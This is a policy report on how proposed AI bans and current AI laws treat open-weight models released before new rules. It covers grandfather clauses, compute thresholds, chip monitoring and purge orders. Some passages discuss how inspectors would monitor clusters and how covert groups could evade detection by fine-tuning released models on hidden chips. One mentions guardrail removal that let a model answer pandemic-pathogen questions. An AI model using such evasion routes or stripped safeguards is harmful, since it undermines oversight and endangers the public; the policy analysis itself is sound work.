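# Grandfathering Thresholds for Released Open-Weight Models Under an AI Ban

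## What would it mean to grandfather an open-weight model?

Grandfathering something means exempting it from a new ban because it existed before the ban. For example, a city that forbids new petrol stations on residential streets may let existing ones stay open. If governments banned the development of more capable artificial intelligence, lawmakers would have to decide whether people may keep the many strong AI models that companies have already published as files anyone can download.

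No general AI ban exists. The idea comes from people who think that nobody will work out how to make superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best humans at almost every intellectual task) safe before somebody builds it. Some of them have drafted treaties to stop anyone from trying, aimed mainly at the next generation of models. If a treaty stopped new training but ignored models people have already downloaded, a good deal of capability would remain in private hands, and the holders could keep improving it. Ordering everyone to delete their models would take away tools that people use for harmless work, and governments may have no way to enforce the order.

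### What people download

An AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers, often many billions, until the model's outputs become useful. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) compares the weights to dials that shape what the model produces. Anyone who has the file containing the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

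Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access to these closed models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and alter. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) reserves the term "open-source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe the formal open-source definition requires. A regulator who has only the weights may therefore find it hard to establish how the developer trained the model.

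A model's training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train it, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimates that training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or nearly ten trillion trillion operations.

Most of that usually goes into one large first run, which produces a base model. Everything after it is post-training, including fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Post-training can matter a great deal. When the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it wrote that the model had the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that "every gain comes from post-training", as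 noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports.

Running a finished model, called inference, uses computing power too. Many models do better on hard problems when they can use more of it, for instance by reasoning longer before they answer. Users can also make a model more capable without changing its weights by adding scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools or memory, retries failed steps, or coordinates several copies of the model.

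Suppose a small accountancy firm downloads an open-weight model. An employee fine-tunes it on a few thousand of the firm's old tax returns and letters, using a rented server, then writes a program that lets the model open incoming mail, look up a client's records, fill in a return, check the sums in a spreadsheet and start again if they do not add up. The firm now has an agent, meaning a model that takes a series of actions towards a goal. It also has a derivative model, since the weights no longer match the published ones. The original developer knows nothing about this. If a ban arrived the following month, its drafters would have to say whether to assess the file the firm downloaded, the file it made, or the whole system with its tools attached. These three may differ considerably in what they can do.

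### The four choices

A ban on new development leaves four broad ways to treat models that are already out.

A grandfather clause could exempt every model released by a cut-off date, and the law would then need to specify little more than that date. This is the easiest rule to write and the least disruptive, but it keeps even the strongest downloadable models legal. It also gives developers a reason to rush out whatever models they have before the cut-off.

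A ban could spare only the models below some line and purge those above it. A purge is a legal order to delete, stop hosting and stop using a released model. The drafters could draw the line by training compute, size, tested capability or release date, but each of these can put a model on the wrong side. They would also have to account for what people might turn a legal model into.

The law could exempt models by name. Officials would keep a list, and any model not on it would be illegal, however weak it was. Holders of the original files would know whether their copies were legal. An altered copy, such as the accountancy firm's, would not be on the list, so the law would need a rule for derivatives.

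The ban could also exempt no released models. That would avoid any dispute about where to draw the line, but people would lose useful models. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on a phone with no signal. Such a model has no plausible part in building superintelligence, but a ban without exemptions would remove it too. In Mozilla's 2026 developer survey, 79% of respondents used open models, so such a ban would turn many people into offenders, or at least require them to delete files.

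### How weights differ from other spared goods

When lawmakers let people keep old cars or refrigerators, they can usually expect few to be left after some decades, because manufacturers stop making them and the existing ones break down. Very little of this applies to model weights.

Anyone who has a model's weights can make perfect copies at almost no cost, so a cut-off date can fix how many different models remain legal but not, by itself, how many copies exist. Weights also don't wear out. A properly stored file will give the same results in thirty years as it does today, and a holder who worries that a disk is failing can make another copy. Normally, people abandon old models when better ones appear. A ban would stop this, because no better legal models would appear to replace the grandfathered ones.

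Holders can also improve a grandfathered model. Someone who finds a better way to fine-tune a popular model can publish the result, and everyone else who has the model can use it. Unlike a grandfathered refrigerator, a grandfathered model may therefore be considerably more capable five years into a ban than on the day the ban began.

Finally, the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall it, whereas a car company can recall a faulty car and the operator of a closed AI model can switch it off. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that developers who release weights lose the ability to revoke access, update safety guardrails or prevent misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). A purge order addressed to the developer would affect only the developer's own copies.

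Governments still have one physical means of control, because weights are useless without hardware. The largest open models need far more hardware than a home computer offers, so officials could look for the machines and the companies that rent them out. This would be less effective for smaller models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best AI from a year or less earlier.

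### How strong the released models are

The stakes of grandfathering open-weight models depend on how good the models are, and by late 2026 they are very good. The newest measurement, dated 3 December 2026, comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which used an index of general ability to find when a publicly available closed model had first reached each leading open-weight model's score. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

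These lags grow by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Under a ban that froze development, the lag would keep growing even though no closed model had improved, so it would become a poor guide. The 31-point gap on the index would be more useful, and the holders of the open model could try to close it.

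Other measurements give a wider gap. Epoch compared open and closed models day by day from January to late May 2026 and found an average lag of four months, using a lenient test that counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed one was better by a statistically significant margin. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag was six months. Epoch gives two reasons why its figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and closed laboratories do not always release their best work.

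*How far behind are open models?* supports the first of these reasons. It analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the frontier by about eight months. For hacking skills, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a gap of 4–7 months in the summer of 2026, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a similar gap in October with a newer open model. An estimate of three months is therefore probably too low, and a lag of more than a year would be hard to reconcile with any of these results.

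For a ban, how capable open-weight models are may matter more than how far they lag behind the frontier. A rule that exempted all released models would exempt GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 took security fixes for the Firefox browser that had been published but not yet distributed and turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

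### Kimi K3 and the dispute of July 2026

Washington came close to facing this question in the summer of 2026, for reasons mostly unrelated to superintelligence. On 16 July, Moonshot released Kimi K3 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* recounts that the model came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, which alarmed Silicon Valley.

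Government testers found Kimi K3 weaker than the strongest American models at attacking a simulated company network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

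Officials reacted mainly to the model's origin. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could sanction Chinese laboratories that release open-weight models. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distillation, meaning that it trained the model on the outputs of a stronger one from Anthropic. CyberScoop reported that the administration also considered an executive order to restrict American access to Chinese open models.

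Twenty-five companies responded on 24 July with Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They asked for targeted legal and commercial measures against the unlawful copying of closed models and warned against "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models". None of them sold access to a closed frontier model, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted. Google and OpenAI, which do sell such access, signed that weekend, and Microsoft later counted more than 270 signatories. Anthropic did not sign, and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused the company of using safety to protect its business.

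Amodei replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He accepted that nobody can withdraw weights after release and that open models may therefore carry more risk. But he argued that banning American businesses from using them would not reduce that risk, because the people likely to misuse them are not legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

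His argument about businesses applies to any purge, since only the law-abiding would delete their copies. It is weaker against the ban that opponents of superintelligence want, because they also worry about legitimate companies. A well-funded, lawful laboratory could build something stronger from a released model.

By mid-October the US government had neither banned Chinese open-weight models outright nor put their developers on the Entity List, the trade blacklist that would have required American companies to get a licence, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Zhou describes narrower restrictions, including procurement bans. A White House plan for voluntary vetting of advanced AI would exempt lower-cost open models, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in August in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.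 On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely, which the Select Committee on the CCP welcomed in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Such limits may push Z.ai's next model into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026). They do not affect the copies of Kimi K3 that people already have.

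## What do proposals for an AI ban do with models already released?

The most detailed draft of a ban on superintelligence would let people keep every AI model that exists on the day the ban takes effect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop anyone from training more capable systems, possibly for decades. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. They offer the text as an example for negotiators and call its numbers guesses.

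Other proposals treat released models quite differently. One would make it illegal to possess the larger ones.

### The MIRI limits

The MIRI draft restricts training runs by how much computation they use. It bans new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must show its code and data to an international technical body, and inspectors from both the United States and China must visit the site and approve the run in writing. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission.

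The draft classes any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, which it bans above 10²³ FLOP. Without that definition, a company could call further training of a strong released model a new run and add up to 10²⁴ FLOP to the compute already used to train it. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the 10²³ FLOP limit is about 1% of the original training compute. Whether that is tight enough depends on how much fine-tuning can improve an older model. The draft also has no rule for adding up several smaller runs.

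The approval requirement would hardly affect small users. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (model weight) for each token (word fragment) of text. If the accountancy firm described earlier fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens, it would use about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, thousands of times less than the amount that would require approval.

Scher and colleagues spare existing models mainly because they see no way to remove them. They count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had published the weights of many of these, so "it is not feasible to prevent people from using them". Scher and colleagues think governments can still prevent large modifications, because these require many chips.

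The MIRI draft defends a limit below the level that existing models have reached by citing the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the START nuclear treaty of 1991, which also set limits below what countries already had. Those treaties were harsher because they made countries get rid of the excess, and the naval treaty even listed the ships to scrap by name. The MIRI draft doesn't require existing models to be destroyed, presumably because models, unlike battleships, can be copied.

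An earlier version of the text appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its *Article II* classes the training of old models the same way, and its *Article IV* sets the same three limits. But the two versions treat substantial changes to a released model differently. Suppose a hospital planned to spend 5 × 10²² FLOP adapting an open model to medical records. Under the earlier version, the hospital could go ahead if officials had not replied within 30 days, unless they extended the deadline. The later draft requires written approval from both inspectors, so either government could stop the project.

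Both versions allow exceptions for work such as medical technology. The earlier one requires a two-thirds vote of the treaty's executive council. The later one lets the head of the technical body decide, subject to a veto by the United States or China. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, repeated the three limits unchanged.

### Running an old model

The draft relies on controlling chips. Any cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them for permitted work. Scher and colleagues expect this to include running old models, such as existing versions of ChatGPT.

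Inspectors would therefore need to distinguish running a model from training one. Training with 2025 methods moves far more data between chips, so slow cables between them would obstruct training but still allow models to run. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use, or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it matched. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, so someone with permission to keep a model might still lack the hardware to run it.

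Smaller clusters would stay outside this system, so someone could run a very large open model on them without inspection. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter.

The rules on research are less clear. Article VIII restricts work on better methods for training general-purpose AI, and the draft's definition of "methods used to create frontier models" excludes techniques that don't change the weights, such as prompting. Yet the notes to Article VIII include advances in inference algorithms among the research that a ban would need to cover. A programmer who invents much better scaffolding for an old model could reasonably conclude that the article permits this work but the notes forbid it.

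Article XIII lets the technical body test models that people train or post-train under the agreement. It does not cover old models that nobody has altered. Scher and colleagues recognise that a new prompting method could make an old AI perform much better, and they want the body to watch for such methods. The body's findings could lead it to tighten the limits on training, chips or research, but no article provides for withdrawing a released model that turns out to be dangerous.

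The exemption depends on when a developer created a model, whether or not the developer had released it. No article expressly stops a company from publishing the weights of an older closed model after the agreement takes effect, so the number of capable models in private hands could rise during the ban without anyone training a new one. A cut-off based on the release date would close this gap if the law also prohibited later releases.

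### A ban on possession

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) uses the same threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, but would require states to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above it, by civilians and armed forces alike. The treaty has no exemption for existing models, so anyone with a copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have to delete it. Miotti's summary of this provision mentions only development and leaves out the ban on possession.

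The treaty also has a lower threshold of 10²¹ FLOP. Anyone who develops or uses a system between the two thresholds must show that they follow appropriate safeguards, which might include security requirements, risk assessments or outside audits. The accountancy firm could come under these rules just by running a downloaded model, whereas the MIRI draft would not regulate the firm.

Miotti expected the main threshold to fall as methods improved and provided for a review at least once a year. This makes sense for new development, but under a ban on possession, a model that was legal to download could become illegal to keep a year later.

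The treaty gives governments few means of finding such a person. They would have to report where large concentrations of chips are and prepare emergency plans to stop dangerous models from spreading. Miotti suggests, for example, that such a plan could cut off customers' online access to a model through its application programming interface (API). That would work for a closed model but not for a file on somebody's hard drive. Miotti leaves much of the enforcement to an international agency that states would negotiate later.

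Miotti later co-wrote *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan to hold off superintelligence for twenty years, partly by licensing powerful AI that falls short of it. Licensing is easiest when a developer applies before training a model. A government that adopted the plan would still need a rule for weights people had downloaded before licences were required.

### The Center for AI Policy's exemption

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, reached the same conclusion two years before MIRI. In 2023 its founder wrote online that the group would exempt existing open models. The group aimed to stop open models from advancing further, and the founder accepted that recalling those already released was intractable.

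The Center for AI Policy published a draft law, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, in April 2024. Its *Model Legislation* (2024) presents the act as a system of permits, hardware monitoring, legal liability and emergency powers. The act was a licensing law rather than a general ban, but its drafters also had to decide how to treat models already released.

The bill that blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed section by section in *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* (2024) had a grandfather clause for existing systems. Systems whose final training run used less than 10²⁴ FLOP would initially be classed as low-concern and face no restrictions. Those above the line would need monthly tests. Systems near the frontier, or with capabilities that posed major security risks, would need permits, including one to hold the weights and another to deploy the system.

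Getting a deployment permit for an open model would have been very difficult. Officials would have scored each application on, among other things, the developer's plans to trace how people used the model, prevent dangerous modifications and shut the model down if necessary. A developer who has published the weights can do none of these things. Mowshowitz thought an open model would fail five of the eight considerations, and concluded that the law would have to forbid any high-concern model with open weights. But the bill directed officials to weigh the benefits of openness and make no automatic decisions.

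If Mowshowitz was right, the grandfather clause would have exempted an older open model, while a newer one that was equally capable and equally dangerous could hardly have obtained a permit. This may still be the best a legislator can do, since refusing a permit can keep a model's weights private only if they haven't already been released.

The bill would still have let the president act later in an emergency, by seizing model weights or ordering a general moratorium for up to a year, or longer if Congress agreed. Seizure would be useful if one company had the only copy of a model, but if a model had thousands of holders, seizure would face the same difficulty that led the group to exempt existing models.

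### The case for sparing released models

The strongest reason to exempt models already released is that removing every copy would require officials to search private computers. Scher and colleagues discuss a future in which consumer computers can train dangerous AI. They doubt that governments could monitor such machines at all and call doing so "certainly not morally desirable". Officials looking for released weights would face the same problem as soon as the ban began.

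A partly successful purge could also make defence harder. Hospitals and software companies would delete their copies, but criminals could keep theirs and use them to look for flaws in the hospitals' systems. Security staff would then have to find and repair those flaws with weaker tools, unless the law gave them special permission.

Purging all the strong open-weight models would also harm research. The MIRI proposal calls for a halt to give people time to work out how to control advanced AI, and that work needs models to study. A university can examine an open-weight model's internal workings without a company's consent. If the law removed all the strong ones, only a few licensed laboratories might be able to do this research.

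Banning models already released could also provoke more opposition. Most of the developers in Mozilla's 2026 survey use open models. Many of them might accept a ban on stronger future models, which they have never had, but they would probably fight much harder to keep software their businesses already depend on. Scher and colleagues describe their relatively permissive approach as an attempt to balance these costs against the risks, and they want a treaty that countries might sign.

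They also see continued use as a reason for countries to join. Under the draft, members may operate large clusters of AI chips under inspection, and non-members may not buy the chips. A country that withdraws must give up its large clusters and help the others confirm that it can no longer deploy dangerous AI, including systems above the agreement's limits. If members had to delete their best models as well, they would have less to gain from joining. But most of this incentive comes from the chips, because a country that stayed out could download the same weights as everyone else.

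### The case against

People can misuse the models that a ban exempts. A grandfather clause would keep GLM-5.3, which can produce cheap attacks on Firefox, legal for as long as the ban lasted. An order to delete existing copies may not help much, because criminals can ignore it, but an order to stop hosting the weights would at least make it harder for new people to get them. An order against hosting would not require the government to search anyone's home.

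Covert projects are a more serious worry for opponents of superintelligence. A group that starts from a released model can skip the large first training run, the part inspectors would be most likely to notice. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and a hundred would need 117 days. The limit for altering an old model is a tenth of that, so sixteen H100s could reach it in about 73 days and a hundred in about 12.

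Those times matter because small clusters are hard to find. According to the proposal, detection may become quite difficult below a hundred chips, and the timetable allows two years to register all clusters above sixteen. In that time, a group with a hundred hidden chips could reach the limit for altering an old model about sixty times. This limit is therefore much harder to enforce than the limit on new training, even though the proposal's case for sparing old models depends on it.

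Against a secret government AI project, finding the chips is likely to help more than ordering everyone to delete released weights. A government that can hide a hundred chips can also hide a disk with the weights on it, so a deletion order would not solve the problem.

The other danger is that people could use old models to do AI research. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods have historically cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. If old models helped researchers keep up that pace in secret, then after two years a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what had required 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start, so the training limits would restrict capability less each year. The draft bans such research, but inspectors might see only chips running a permitted model. They would need to know what the model was working on, which Scher and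 colleagues concede is much harder to verify than whether someone is training a new one.

### Would the exemption still be safe?

MIRI's proposal spares old models on the assumption that merely running them is not too dangerous. MIRI writes that governments must control inference as well as training if somebody has already trained a system that could cause catastrophic harm through inference, or one that can substantially automate AI development. It adds that the AIs of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to advance the creation of superintelligence much through such automation.

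An agreement signed in December 2026 would exempt much stronger models. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches the score that a closed model first reached at the start of September 2026. Some of the tests described earlier put open models further behind, by as much as ten months. Even then, the best of them would be about as capable as the closed models of February 2026, half a year after the August 2025 judgement. The clause would therefore exempt open-weight models more capable than any model, open or closed, that the public could use in August 2025.

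The draft exempts models that exist when the agreement enters into force, so every month of negotiation can add stronger models to the exemption, even if the text stays the same. The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP does not prevent this, because it applies only to training after that date.

Today's open models may still meet the condition set by Scher and colleagues. Cheap attacks on a web browser are serious, but they fall well short of the catastrophe the condition is concerned with. Whether an open model could substantially automate AI development is a separate question, and a general ability score is not enough to settle it. Negotiators would have to test the strongest released models for this before agreeing to exempt them. The tests would need good scaffolding and plenty of computing power, since a determined holder would run the models that way.

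If a model failed, the chip rules would need to change as well. The threshold of sixteen H100s is meant to slow illegal training, and it leaves people free to run very large models unobserved. MIRI mentions that the threshold might have to drop to eight, but eight H100s still have 640 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model of about 600 billion parameters at one byte each. To control how people run such a model, inspectors would have to check much smaller machines, the kind of intrusion MIRI hoped to avoid by stopping development early.

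## How do current AI laws treat models released before the rules?

Existing AI laws mostly regulate what developers do when they release a model, and contain little about models people already have. None is a ban, so lawmakers did not have to decide whether a capable old model should stay legal. But they had to choose cut-off dates, compute thresholds and rules for modified models, which a ban would also need.

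### Europe's two-year grace period

The European Union's AI Act began to apply to general-purpose models on 2 August 2025. Under Article 111, developers whose models were on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. After that, the same duties apply to old and new models. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the digital omnibus, which would postpone some rules for high-risk AI systems but not change the 2027 deadline.

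Most of the duties are paperwork. Developers must document how they built the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act excuses open-source developers from the documentation unless their model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of models above that threshold must also test for serious risks and reduce them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls just below the threshold, but *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, points out that officials can designate smaller models as systemic risks.

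Some old models can't fully comply. A developer that trained a model on pirated books in 2023 can't remove the books' influence without retraining it, and may no longer have complete records of the data. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 do not require retraining or "unlearning" where this is impossible. They also excuse developers from recovering information about the training data if it is unavailable or disproportionately hard to retrieve. The developer must instead use its copyright policy and data summary to disclose and justify the gap. A ban with a training compute threshold would need a similar rule for old models whose developers can't document how much compute they used.

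The Act dates a model from its "placing on the market", defined as the first time a developer makes it available in the EU (text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission*, 2026). Later downloads don't change that date. Commercial supply counts even if it is free, so a company can't avoid the Act by giving its weights away. A company that heavily modifies someone else's model may become the provider of a new one. Under the guidelines, the test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

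The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, the products that people build on models. Withdrawal means preventing a system from reaching more users, and recall means getting it returned, taken out of service or disabled. The developer of an open-weight model could take down its own download page but could not carry out a recall.

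The Act's duties for users do not apply to individuals who run AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. A hobbyist with an old model would therefore not have to do anything in August 2027, even if the developer had missed the deadline or gone out of business.

### An export rule that followed the open models

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule did not control published weights. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the strongest open-weight model, since a foreign buyer could already download something better.

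If a company needed a licence to export a closed model, and a competitor published the weights of a stronger model, the company would no longer need the licence. The threshold for requiring a licence rose whenever somebody released a better open model, without officials having to revise it.

This makes sense for exports, but it would be dangerous in a ban. If lawmakers tied the limit on permitted models to the strongest one already public, a developer could legalise every weaker model by publishing one strong one. Companies could do this even under a ban on new training, by publishing closed models they had already trained, so lawmakers would have to set the limit as of a fixed date or prohibit later releases.

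The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with its main requirements. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only at the right chokepoints. In June 2026, the department demanded a licence for exports of two of Anthropic's closed models, which Anthropic could still switch off.

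### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws on the most powerful models: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, all three laws define a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

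This threshold is a hundred times MIRI's limit for new training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reaches about a tenth of the threshold, so it would not count as a frontier model under any of the three laws.

For models above the threshold, the laws apply to some older releases, but only by placing duties on their developers. SB 53 covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model and does not exempt training done before the law took effect. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework for their frontier models, which should also cover any released before that date.

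Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that developers must also publish a transparency report on each frontier model before releasing or modifying it. The report describes the model's capabilities, intended uses and risk assessment results. A developer that released a model in 2025 and has not changed it since does not have to publish this report. The other two state laws work in much the same way.

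Developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. This duty could cover an old model, but it is much less useful if the weights are public. The operator of a closed model can check its usage logs, while the developer of an open-weight model may never find out that a stranger used a downloaded copy to prepare an attack.

CSIS notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose obligations only on developers. Neither law would apply to the accountancy firm with its fine-tuned model, or to a company that hosted the original weights for download, unless that company had also trained a frontier model.

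California's legislature had earlier passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and derivatives, but only the copies they controlled. Lawmakers had added that limit in response to objections about open models. None of the newer bills that CSIS examined from California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes a shutdown requirement.

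### The White House exemption for open models

The federal government began its own review of new models in August 2026, when the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier AI. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the White House had not published the framework by September. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that open-weight models from American companies are exempt. Other reporting said the exemption covers lower-cost open models, and outsiders can't tell which is right while the framework remains secret.

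This exemption depends on whether a model is open and perhaps on who made it, not on when it was released, so it is not really a grandfather clause. Because the testing is voluntary, the exemption does not relieve anybody of a legal duty. Its main effect is that officials will know less about the models they can't later withdraw.

Tech Policy Press' *US government's AI risk review should apply to open weight models* disputes a common defence of the exemption, that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, sometimes in minutes. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. If safeguards are this easy to remove, that is a good reason not to rely on them, but it also makes it more important to test what the model can do without them. Officials deciding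 whether to grandfather a model would need those test results, preferably before its release.

### The Obernolte and Trahan bill

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a broad discussion draft. They presented it as a way to protect Americans from emerging risks while keeping the United States in the lead, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Obernolte's office. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

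In July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the states and has no exemption for models released earlier. A large developer would have a year to publish a safety framework covering each of its frontier models, including old ones. A developer would count as large if it had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Someone who only runs a downloaded model is not a developer under the bill.

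The bill also adds later training to the original total, which the MIRI draft does not do. If a company used 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 2 × 10²⁵ to improve it, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the bill would cover the model. The bill is less clear about cases where one company trains the model and another improves it. The wording refers to fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", but a frontier developer must itself have trained a model using enough compute. A court might have to decide whether the first company's compute counts toward the second company's total. That question would come up often under a ban, since anyone can build on an open-weight model.

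The July bill is stricter than MIRI's draft on older closed models in one respect. It counts publishing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that released the weights of a three-year-old closed model could therefore have to make a new disclosure, even if it had not changed the weights. The disclosure would not stop the release, but a ban could use the same definition to treat publication as a new event and forbid it, which would close the gap in MIRI's exemption.

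The bill would let officials raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. They would review it at least every two years, and any increase would apply only to later obligations. Barring decreases would protect developers from a rule change that brings an old, smaller model under the law. But if somebody found a way to make much smaller models dangerous, officials could respond only by asking Congress for a new law. If training efficiency tripled each year, as in the estimate Scher and colleagues use, a model trained two years from now with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations could match today's 10²⁶ models and remain well below the threshold.

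The bill also has an emergency power. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the bill still fundamentally a visibility bill, but with "a big stick attached".

Anthropic circulated a weaker alternative in October. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a model, and the court would have to consider the harm an order might do to the developer, users and the public (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Harm to users would be easy to show for a popular open-weight model, since thousands of businesses might depend on it. Anthropic said it would revise the draft's language on overriding state laws.

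### The SAFE AI Act

The strongest proposal yet is the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. They published an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Jacobs argued that no industry should police itself and promised emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Maloy stressed clear rules and outside checks before powerful systems go into wide use.

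*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a bill that would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Officials could also limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities, which might amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Of the current bills, this one comes closest to the restrictions that opponents of superintelligence want.

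Most of these powers would apply before release, so they would have little effect on weights that are already public. The emergency power could matter more, because the government might use it against a model already in use. Neither the sponsors' announcement nor Hashim and colleagues describe any duty for people who hold copies of a published model.

Hashim and colleagues praise the bill but consider its timetable its biggest problem. The emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. If open models continued to trail closed ones by ten months or less, people could download a model as good as today's best closed one well before the routine tests began. Many more released models would need grandfathering by the time the law was fully in force.

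Two other bills published by early December would also let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte has not formally joined, would rely on licensed private evaluators. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

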